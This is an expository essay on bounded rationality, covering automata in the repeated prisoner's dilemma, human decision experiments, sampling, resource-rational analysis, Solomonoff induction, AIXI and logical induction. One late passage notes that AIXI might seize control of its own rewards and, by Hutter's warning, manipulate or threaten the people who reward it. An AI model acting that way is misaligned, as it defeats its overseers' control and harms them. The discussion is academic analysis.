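In 1985 Abraham Neyman proved that cooperation can survive even when the players have far more memory than they need to count the rounds. His paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, assumed that players strictly maximise their payoffs and have complete information, with limits on complexity that may be very large. Neyman later gave the exact statement in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any positive whole number k, every sufficiently long game of T rounds has an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for cooperating, provided that the limits on both players' automata lie between T^(1/k) and T^k states. Players may choose their automata at random in this equilibrium. For example,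 if k = 3 and the payoff for cooperating is 3, limits from 10 to a billion states would allow an average above 2.67 in a game of 1,000 rounds, if 1,000 is long enough for the theorem to apply.

Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1994. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, states their theorem for a game of n rounds. If at least one player has fewer than

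$$2^{c_\varepsilon n}\ \text{states},\qquad c_\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{12(1+\varepsilon)}$$

then for large enough n there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − ε points a round. If both players have at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. For an average of 2.9, the formula allows about 190 states for 1,000 rounds and about 6 × 10²² for 10,000. The smaller automaton must not be too small, because a player with only one state cannot punish anyone. Neyman later required the smaller limit to grow with the length of the game, however slowly.

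| Memory allowed in a game of n rounds | What the players can achieve in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| From 2 to n − 1 states each | 3 points a round, using tit-for-tat |
| From n^(1/k) to n^k states each, n large | Within 1/k of 3 points a round |
| Fewer than 2^(c_ε n) states for one player, n large | More than 3 − ε points a round each |
| At least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states each | 1 point a round |

Players with enough states to count the rounds would defect at the end unless they had to use those states for something else. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, summarise Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's solution. Each player begins by giving the other a random series of moves to remember. They cooperate for a while and then prove that they still remember each other's series. If either fails, the other defects for the rest of the game. Remembering the series uses up the memory that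 a player would need to count the rounds.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such patterns work only by using up the machine's memory and will collapse with any noise. A single misread move would look like a failure to remember and set off permanent punishment. The theorems also show only that cooperation is possible. Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every level of memory, and Neyman showed that players with suitable limits can come close to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each at least 1 point.

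Neyman presented the results as a way to reconcile theory with experiments, in which people do not always defect. But counting to ten takes little memory, so limited memory seems an unlikely reason for people to cooperate in a ten-round game. People may find it hard to compare all the possible strategies, since ten rounds allow 2¹⁰²³ of them, or about 10³⁰⁸. Halpern suggests that people use simple rules such as tit-for-tat instead of searching for the best response.

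Russell and Subramanian regarded Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed. But extra memory can hurt players in the repeated game, whereas a mail sorter's best program cannot get worse on a larger machine that runs all its old programs just as fast. Giving both players enough extra memory can reduce their average from nearly 3 points to 1. A player may therefore want a limit, provided that the other player has one too or at least knows about it. The limit must also be credible, because if both players are supposed to be using tit-for-tat, one who secretly acquires n states can gain a point by defecting in the last round.

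### A cap on memory or a price for it

Neyman's players can use every state up to the limit without penalty. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), players want the highest average payoff and, among the automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. The game never ends, so backward induction has no last round to start from, and players who did not care about simplicity could easily cooperate. Yet Rubinstein proved that his players cannot settle into mutual cooperation if each automaton must remain the best choice at every stage of the game.

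Threats take up memory even when nobody carries them out. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. This strategy takes two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. As long as both cooperate, neither uses the punishing state, so each can save a state by always cooperating. Once one player has given up the threat, the other can defect without being punished.

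Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, subtract a fixed amount per state from each player's average payoff. They show that players can preserve a threat by using it at the start. Each automaton defects in the first round and cooperates from then on, but returns to its starting state if the other player does anything unexpected. The starting state is also the punishing state, so a player who removes that state can no longer begin the game correctly.

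With the payoffs used here and a price of λ per state, two such automata earn 3 − 2λ each. The best alternative is a one-state automaton that always defects. It gets 1 and 4 points in alternate rounds, for an average of 2.5 − λ. Cooperation is therefore stable if

$$3-2\lambda\ge2.5-\lambda,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\lambda\le0.5$$

Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other design does better. More generally, the automata can defect for the first N rounds before cooperating. If R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, the highest price that still allows lasting cooperation is

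$$\max_{N\ge1}\frac{N(R-P)-(T-R)}{N(N+1)}$$

which is 0.5 for these payoffs, with N equal to either 1 or 2. A longer opening makes it costlier to set off the punishment, but it also needs more states. Above a price of 2, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

This design works only if the players cannot change their automata during the game. If they can, each will drop the opening state as soon as it has served its purpose, which removes the threat. Muhammad and Joseph confirm that in this case any positive penalty for complexity rules out lasting mutual cooperation, as Rubinstein had found.

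Deducting points for memory can also help. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes a game with a known last round in which players lose points for the memory they use. However small the deduction, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough, because a player who wants to defect in the last round needs extra memory to count the rounds. If each extra state took 0.01 points off a player's total for the whole game, counting would lose more than the single point it gains in any game of more than 102 rounds. This works only if tit-for-tat loses no more points for memory than always cooperating does, since otherwise players would again save points by giving up the threat to retaliate.

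A charge therefore supports cooperation when it applies to counting the rounds and undermines it when it applies to the ability to punish. A cap below n states prevents a player from counting n rounds without adding a charge for the state used to punish. A hard limit is therefore more useful than a charge on every state for two players who both want to cooperate through a game of known length.

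## How limits affect human decisions, studies from 1988

The designer of a mail sorter can work out in advance which program suits each pattern of arrivals. People have to adjust their own methods as they go, often within seconds. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, investigated how well they do this, in work that became a journal article in 1988. One of their problems was a choice among four gambles, each with a different payoff for each of four possible events:

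| Gamble | Event with a 20% chance | 4% chance | 7% chance | 69% chance | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.86 | $1.18 | $4.96 | $0.84 | $2.35 |
| 2 | $1.38 | $3.34 | $8.49 | $2.91 | $3.01 |
| 3 | $8.04 | $1.07 | $0.54 | $6.85 | $6.42 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $0.72 | $0.71 | $8.47 | $6.12 |

Someone with plenty of time could use weighted adding, which here means calculating each gamble's average payoff. They would choose gamble 3, which has the highest average. The lexicographic rule compares only the payoffs for the most likely event and picks gamble 4, which is worth 29 cents less on average. Elimination by aspects also starts with the most likely event, but discards every gamble that pays less than a set minimum. It then repeats this for the next most likely event, and so on until one gamble remains. With a minimum of $5, it discards gambles 1 and 2, then gamble 4.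 This leaves gamble 3 and requires checking only six of the 16 payoffs.

Payne and colleagues wrote ten rules as sequences of elementary steps, such as reading a number or multiplying two numbers. A computer applied each rule to tens of thousands of random problems with two, five or eight options. They scored accuracy from 0 per cent for a random choice to 100 per cent for choosing the option with the highest weighted total. In the example above, the lexicographic rule scores 85 per cent.

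To imitate severe time pressure, the researchers stopped each rule after 50 steps. Weighted adding needs about 28 steps for two options with two attributes each, but 400 for eight options with eight attributes each. If a rule ran out of steps, the computer chose the best option it had examined so far. For rules that eliminate options, it chose at random from the options left.

| Rule | Average steps without a limit | No limit, similar weights | No limit, unequal weights | 50 steps, similar weights | 50 steps, unequal weights |
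| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted adding | 160 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| Equal weights (add the payoffs, ignore the probabilities) | 85 | 89% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 69% | 90% | 47% | 59% |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 67% | 66% | 49% | 65% |
| Satisficing | 49 | 32% | 31% | 30% | 23% |

Weighted adding did badly under the limit because it often ran out of steps before it reached some of the options. Looking briefly at every option usually worked better than looking thoroughly at a few. The best shortcut depended on the probabilities. Equal weights worked well when the probabilities were similar, and the lexicographic rule worked well when one event was much more likely than the rest.

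Satisficing set a minimum for every attribute, regardless of how much each one mattered. The table covers problems in which one option could be worse than another in every respect. When the researchers removed such options, satisficing scored between 3 and 7 per cent even without a limit, barely better than choosing at random. It would have had an advantage if the options had arrived one at a time, as offers on a house do, but here they were all available from the start.

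### What people did with 15 seconds

Sixteen students at Duke University then chose among gambles like these, with a chance to win real money. The numbers were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the computer could record what the students looked at and in what order. They made each of 20 choices twice, once with no time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds. In pilot tests, people with no limit had taken about 50 seconds per choice.

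With a 15-second limit, the students opened 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely event. They also seemed to compare gambles on one event at a time more often, as the lexicographic rule does, but this change was small and just missed statistical significance. In the first half of the session, their accuracy was 33 per cent under the limit and 63 per cent without it. In the second half, the figures were 63 and 61 per cent, so practice had removed the loss.

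The students changed their approach more clearly when one event was much more likely than the others, whether or not they were short of time. Each rule takes the same number of steps no matter how the probabilities are spread, so the students were probably responding to differences in accuracy.

Ten other students had 25 seconds. They worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but showed no sign of changing their method. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change methods only if that is not enough. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison between two small groups. In *The effects of task demands and cognitive resources on information acquisition*, Peron (2007) complained that researchers still had not systematically tested the idea that people use simpler methods when a decision exceeds their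 mental resources. *When time is money* reports experiments in which there was no deadline but every delay was costly. People generally adapted to this too, though they sometimes failed to.

### How many times to imagine the outcome

People can also save time by thinking less about what they already know. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked how many possible outcomes a person should imagine before choosing. They call each imagined outcome a sample and assume that its chance of coming to mind equals its probability given what the person knows. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic once and take whichever route looks clearer, or picture it three times and follow the majority.

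Suppose that one sample leads to the right choice 70 per cent of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

If each sample and each action takes one second, a person who takes one sample per choice makes 30 choices a minute and gets 21 right, while a person who takes three makes 15 and gets about 12 right.

| Samples per choice | Chance of being right | Right per minute, 1-second actions | Right minus wrong per minute, 1-second actions | Right per hour, 100-second actions |
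| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 70% | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 11.8 | 8.5 | 27.4 |

Guessing does better than taking one sample or three if there is no penalty for mistakes, because a person who doesn't stop to think makes 60 choices a minute. If each mistake cancels out a correct choice, taking one sample is the best of the three policies. When an action takes 100 seconds, the two extra seconds needed to take three samples instead of one hardly reduce the number of choices, so three samples do better.

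In Vul and colleagues' own model, samples are less useful than this because the driver's knowledge is itself uncertain. If the bridge is faster on 70 per cent of mornings, one sample favours the bridge 70 per cent of the time, and the driver is right on only 58 per cent of mornings (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Three samples raise this to 61 per cent. With unlimited samples, the driver would choose the bridge every time and still be right on only 70 per cent of mornings.

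Vul and colleagues assumed that the likelier option's probability could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. Average accuracy is then 50 per cent with a guess, 67 per cent with one sample, 70 per cent with three and 75 per cent with unlimited thought, so the first sample brings two-thirds of the possible improvement. If a wrong choice loses as much as a correct one gains, one sample is best when an action takes up to nine times as long as a sample, and three are best when it takes nine to 25 times as long.

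People often choose as if they had taken only one sample. When one of two levers pays off 70 per cent of the time, many people choose it about 70 per cent of the time, although they would win more by always choosing it. Vul and colleagues compared 25 experiments of this kind and estimated the number of samples from how often people chose the better option. People seemed to take more samples when more money depended on the choice (a correlation of 0.61), though the experiments also differed in other ways.

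Another explanation is that each person knows very little. In a 2006 study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to guess the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible estimate, but individual answers varied about as much as likely baking times do. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that this pattern could arise if each person remembered only a few examples. Vul and colleagues reply that when people guess the same quantity twice, the second guess resembles the first less when the gap between them is longer. This suggests that people know more than they use for any one guess.

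Deciding from a single sample can be disastrous when one outcome is far worse than the rest. Someone considering Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, would imagine surviving five times out of six. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may avoid this problem by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. They also concede that one accurate sample may take a lot of calculation, so a person who takes only one may still have thought for a long time.

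### Simple rules that win when computation is free

In the examples so far, simple methods do better because thinking takes time. A simple method can also do better when computation is unlimited, if there is too little data to support a more complicated one.

Suppose the dispatcher wants to estimate the average unloading time at each of 20 customers, and has records of two visits to each. Visits to the same customer vary with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, while the customers' true averages vary with a standard deviation of only 3. The dispatcher could use each customer's own two-visit average, or use the average of all 40 visits for everyone. The expected squared error of an estimate is

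$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

where bias is how far the method is off on average, and variance is how much its estimates would change with a different set of records. The separate averages have no bias but a variance of 36/2, or 18. The overall average ignores real differences between customers, which gives an average squared bias of 9, but its variance is only 36/40, or 0.9. Its error is therefore 9.9, little more than half that of the separate averages.

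With ten visits to each customer, the separate averages have an error of 3.6 and the overall average has an error of 9.2, so the more detailed method is more accurate. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off. A faster computer would not change it, because both methods take only a few additions.

Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule for deciding which of two things is larger, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks clues in order of reliability, for example whether a city is the national capital, and goes by the first clue that favours one of them. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, which gives every clue its own weight, on 20 real data sets. On the cases used to set the regression weights, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, regression was right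 68 per cent of the time and take-the-best 71 per cent, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues out of 7.7. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) found that rules of this kind learn a great deal from a few examples.

To find the best mix of 25 assets with a standard optimiser, an investor has to estimate 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. Putting an equal amount into each asset requires no estimates. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 optimising methods on seven sets of data, and none was consistently better than equal shares. They calculated that, for 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares.

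Other comparisons gave less support to the simplest methods. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the portfolio study had tested optimisers under conditions that made estimation errors especially harmful. Their own fairly simple methods, which adjusted the shares as estimates of risk and return changed, beat equal shares. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that take-the-best was not noticeably better at comparing cities than several other learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees.

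Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love explained much of this in 2018 by proving that take-the-best and equal weighting are extreme cases of a statistical method that starts with assumptions about the weights and revises them as data come in. Ordinary regression, which makes no such assumptions, is the opposite extreme. Methods between the two did best in all their simulations. A method between the extremes also does best on the unloading times. With two visits per customer, giving one-third of the weight to the customer's own average and two-thirds to the overall average reduces the error to 6.8. Simple rules may therefore beat ordinary regression when data are scarce, but a method that gives each clue a suitable weight can beat both.

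### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. A researcher specifies the problem someone has to solve, the mental operations available and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then works out which procedure makes the best use of those operations and compares it with what people do. Lieder and Griffiths treat the brain's limits as fixed for this analysis.

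The approach can explain features of human thinking that an unlimited reasoner would not need. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the example of the Rubik's cube. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve the cube from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest people take around 50, partly because they aim for intermediate goals such as completing one side, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

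Lieder and Griffiths also hope to explain some well-known errors. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the United Nations had more or fewer African countries than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the number of countries, and their estimates were higher when the wheel had shown a high number. One explanation is that people start from the number they have just seen, called the anchor, and adjust their estimate step by step but stop too early. Stopping early may be sensible if each step takes time.

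Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested how penalties for time and mistakes affect people's estimates. In the first experiment, 24 people predicted when a man would board a bus, given the timetable, examples of earlier delays and the time he reached the stop. Their answers looked as if they had started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved part of the way towards the correct time. They moved 31 per cent of the way when each second lost them points, compared with 51 per cent when it did not. When errors lost them points, they moved 50 per cent of the way, compared with 32 per cent when errors did not. They adjusted most, by 58 per cent, when only errors were penalised, and least, by 20 per cent, when only time was.

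People clearly took more care when care was worth more. It is less clear that they were adjusting from an anchor, because the correct time was partly random. Even a perfect forecaster's answers would have seemed to stop short of it, and hasty answers would have seemed to fall even further short. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchor, showed the same pattern. But Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that people adjust steadily in one direction away from an anchor, so people may trade time for accuracy in some other way.

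### Can the theory fail a test?

Critics object that a researcher can choose how much time and effort to assume thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. Under Vul and colleagues' assumptions, taking three samples makes the best use of a person's time if an action takes between nine and 25 times as long as a sample, and taking one sample is best if the ratio is below nine. Vul and colleagues think a ratio of about ten is reasonable for most laboratory tasks, but call this speculation. Without a separate measurement of how long a sample takes, a researcher could describe either choice as rational.

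The bus experiment avoids this problem because the researchers set the charges beforehand. If people had adjusted less when errors became costly, that would have counted against the theory. But the much simpler idea that people try harder when effort is rewarded predicts the same changes. Only numerical predictions can distinguish the two ideas, and Lieder and colleagues report that their model did better than several alternatives in quantitative comparisons.

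A second objection is that the supposedly rational procedure may itself take too much computation. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that for many of the problems psychologists study, even a good approximation to the ideal inference is intractable. Vul and colleagues assume in their model that people can draw accurate samples. Conitzer and Sandholm's results on planning computations suggest that finding the best procedure may be harder still.

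One reply is that people may not have to derive good procedures themselves, because evolution and experience have largely supplied them. The students who recovered their accuracy after 20 choices are a small example. But evolution and learning have limits too, and may not find the best procedure. Researchers also have to find that procedure before they can compare people with it. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes how machine learning can find it automatically for gambles hidden behind boxes, like those in the Duke experiments. That makes the theory testable for choices among a few gambles, but someone choosing a career has far more ways to decide, and nobody can yet calculate which is best.

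## Ideal reasoners with unlimited computation, from 2000

A computer with unlimited time and memory could play perfect chess, or find the shortest route through any number of stops, by trying every possibility. It still could not choose someone's career or drive their car, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, used this contrast to argue that unlimited computing power would not make artificial intelligence trivial. The best reason to study unbounded procedures is that they can establish what a good answer is before anyone works out how to find one efficiently.

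In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that it had a person inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess player can answer a move in many ways. Poe had noticed what makes chess hard to compute, but he lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves. Shannon described an exhaustive search of this kind in 1950, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997.

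### Predicting with every possible program

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published an ideal method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s when one knows nothing about its source except that some program generates it. The method considers every program that prints the sequence so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin ℓ times. If x is the sequence so far and U is a general-purpose computer, the total weight is

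$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), the share of this weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. Suppose the sequence is 010101 and only two programs fit it. A 20-bit program alternates 0 and 1 for ever, and a 30-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the method assigns a probability of about 99.9% to the next symbol being 0.

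The method learns quickly. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method can give the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence, because ξ at least halves each time and can never fall below 2^(−1,000). Changing the computer U makes little difference in the long run, because translating programs from one computer to another adds only a fixed number of bits. Solomonoff also proved that if the source is partly random, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, provided that those probabilities are computable.

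Nobody can carry the method out, because no procedure can determine in general whether a program that has printed nothing for a year will ever print x. Running more programs for longer brings the total weight found closer to ξ, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, calls such predictions "limit computable", meaning that a procedure can produce estimates that eventually settle, with no guarantee of how soon.

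No computable predictor, however well designed, can learn every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and then prints whichever symbol it gave the lower probability, so the predictor is wrong every time. The same argument works under a time limit, since for any predictor that takes a second per symbol, a program with slightly more time can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong.

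### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only watches. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, extended it in 2000 to an agent, later called AIXI, that acts and receives rewards. In round k the agent takes an action a_k and receives an input e_k, which includes a reward r_k. Each program q that turns actions into inputs is a possible world. If the agent cares about rewards up to round m, it chooses

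$$a_k=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the total weight of all the worlds that fit both the past and one possible future. The rest of the formula resembles Shannon's search of a chess game, except that the agent averages over the world's possible responses, while Shannon's program assumes the opponent will choose the move that is worst for it.

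Suppose an agent has only ever pressed the left of two buttons, and has received a reward of 1 each time. Two programs fit this record, a 10-bit program in which the right button gives nothing and a 12-bit program in which it gives 3. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent has one press left, it should press left, because the right button gives 0.6 on average. If it has three presses left, pressing left every time gives a total of 3. Trying the right button first gives a total of 9 with probability 0.2 and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. AIXI therefore experiments when it has enough time to use what it learns, without needing a separate rule.

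AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns a higher expected reward across all computable worlds, weighted in this way, although another agent may do better in a particular world. For example, if an agent must first choose between two doors, and one of them locks it away from all future rewards, it cannot learn in time which door to avoid. The average also depends on the choice of U. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that with a perverse choice of U, AIXI may keep to a bad habit for ever, because it gives too much weight to worlds that punish any change.

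The formula counts only rounds of experience, not the computing done between them. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key. The rule for decrypting it is short (find the two prime factors of the key and use them), so AIXI needs little experience to learn it. Finding the factors could take an ordinary computer longer than anyone can wait, but AIXI has unlimited computation.

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's method, but it considers only computable worlds, so none of them can contain another AIXI. Two AIXIs playing poker would each give zero probability to the truth about their opponent. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves it with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the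 device. Such an oracle answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction.

A procedure can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the version of AIXI built on such an oracle therefore has an interruptible algorithm, which no one has shown for the original, but that the model is still computationally unbounded. Being able to stop the algorithm at any moment is of little use without a performance profile.

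Kusum used the same device to improve prediction. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the one before and the others follow no computable pattern. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to predict rain from clouds without being able to predict the clouds. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn to predict the repeated bits, though a version rescaled to give proper probabilities succeeds. Kusum proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle also learns such partial patterns.

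### Adding limits

In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way for a real computer to search through all programs for one that solves a given problem, provided that solutions are easy to check. Levin search runs every program at once, but gives a program of ℓ bits only about 2^(−ℓ) of the time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. If a 30-bit program would find the solution in one millisecond on its own, the search finds it in about 2³⁰ milliseconds, or 12 days.

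| Length of a program that needs one millisecond | Time for Levin search to find its answer |
| --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text.

Levin search is as fast as the best program for a problem, apart from a constant factor. If P equals NP, for instance, it already finds solutions to solvable SAT formulas in polynomial time, even though nobody knows which program finds them. But if the shortest fast program has 1,000 bits, the constant is about 10³⁰¹, which makes the search useless in practice.

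*The program is still there* (2026) describes an algorithm that Hutter published in 2002 to avoid this factor. The algorithm takes at most five times the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, plus a multiple of the time needed to compute that limit, plus a fixed amount. Hutter concedes that the fixed amount is even larger than the factor it replaces.

Hutter had also designed a bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each one t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a bad program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward.

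Each decision then takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If t steps take one millisecond and l is 100 bits, a decision takes 4 × 10¹⁹ years, or about three billion times the age of the universe. For the 8-megabyte chess computer that Russell and Subramanian considered, l would be 67 million bits. The search for proofs happens only once, but Hutter expects it to take much longer than all the decisions together, because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program.

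AIXItl is therefore bounded, but it needs more computation than anyone has. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within its limits, but only when programs are judged by the reward they can prove they will earn. A chess program that learned from training to play superbly, but had no proof of its strength, would get no credit for its play.

Practical versions are not universal. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) describes MC-AIXI, a 2011 program that uses a much narrower class of models and simulates only a sample of possible futures. It learned simple games such as tic-tac-toe. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent that predicts the total reward over the next several rounds directly, without modelling the world, though its ideal form also includes every possible predictor.

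### Should designers start from the ideal?

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, have defended unbounded analysis by arguing that someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing does not yet understand it. Nobody can write a program that would reliably do what people want, even on an impossibly large computer. In their view, alignment is where chess was in Poe's time, so faster machines alone will not solve it.

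The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, since any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. But it does not follow that people must understand a problem before they solve it. Engineers who cannot define a cat can still train a program to recognise one, because they can test the results on photographs. The case for understanding first is stronger when a mistake would be hard to detect or impossible to undo, which is what alignment researchers fear.

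AIXI gave critics their first fully specified example of an agent that might seize control of its own rewards. Its formula maximises the rewards the agent receives, so it clearly favours seizing control of them whenever that yields more than earning them. Hutter himself warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it.

Defenders of the method concede that it can go wrong, for example by assuming away the hard part of a problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an AI system could safely design a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing, the system could simulate each possible successor exactly and see what it did. But a system can do this only if it is larger than its successor, and the purpose of building a successor is usually to get something more capable. The simulation does not address the hard part, which is how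 to trust a machine whose actions one cannot predict in detail. MIRI's researchers therefore required the system to approve a successor without knowing exactly what it would do. They then studied systems that reason about successors by logical proof, and found difficulties they did not know how to solve.

Another danger is hiding the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. Someone could design a chess program that always plays the move of greatest "ideal goodness", and write all the code except the part that calculates ideal goodness. AIXI's formula treats the agent as separate from the world, so it doesn't account for actions that damage the agent's own hardware. A theorist could similarly add a term for the value of such effects, but that wouldn't help unless someone could say how to compute it. The usual test is whether one could write the whole program, given a large enough computer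 to run it on. The test doesn't catch every mistake, because nobody can run the program to see what it does.

Russell and Subramanian took the opposite view of where design should begin. They traced calculative rationality, the aim of finding the right answer eventually, to John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, and agreed that it was probably the right priority in the field's early years. But their belief, "albeit unproven", was that the simple designs it produced might be poor starting points for programs that must work within limits, and that the theory behind those designs could not guide the search for better ones.

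Their own mail sorter supports their view, because nobody would arrive at its series of quick networks by speeding up the single most accurate one. The chess programs that beat the best human players in the 1990s support the other side, because they still searched part of Shannon's tree.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Russell and Subramanian's best program for a machine is also an ideal, and nobody could find it by comparing all the candidates. They used it to define their goal, and objected only to using an ideal as a first draft of the program.

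### A market in mathematical claims

Researchers at MIRI developed logical induction to try to say what limited reasoners should believe about mathematics. Savage had found no way to let a bettor be unsure about a digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Over time, a slow process proves more theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices.

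The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner always prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell one share for each of 1,000 digits, collecting $200 and paying out about $100, and can repeat this forever. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for old bets to be settled before making many new ones. A logical inductor must therefore bring its price for later digits close to 10 cents, assuming no fast method predicts them better.

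Prices must also converge. If the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute such prices. On day n, their algorithm simulates the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders. It limits how much each can lose and combines them, giving less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combination makes almost no money, whatever turns out to be true. The combination eventually includes every efficient trader, so none can make unlimited profits.

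In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1. A logical inductor can also learn a pattern long before it can check the individual cases. If a certain program only prints 0 or 1, the inductor learns to predict this even for runs it has not had time to carry out.

No computable set of fixed probabilities could be consistent in this way. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that if every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, the probabilities are not even definable in the language of arithmetic. Under a weaker condition based on provability, they are definable but still not computable. A logical inductor's prices are computable every day because they need to be consistent only in the limit.

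*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical inductors for programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Some existing designs cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate too. A logical inductor could give a probability that the other program will cooperate while the search for a proof continues.

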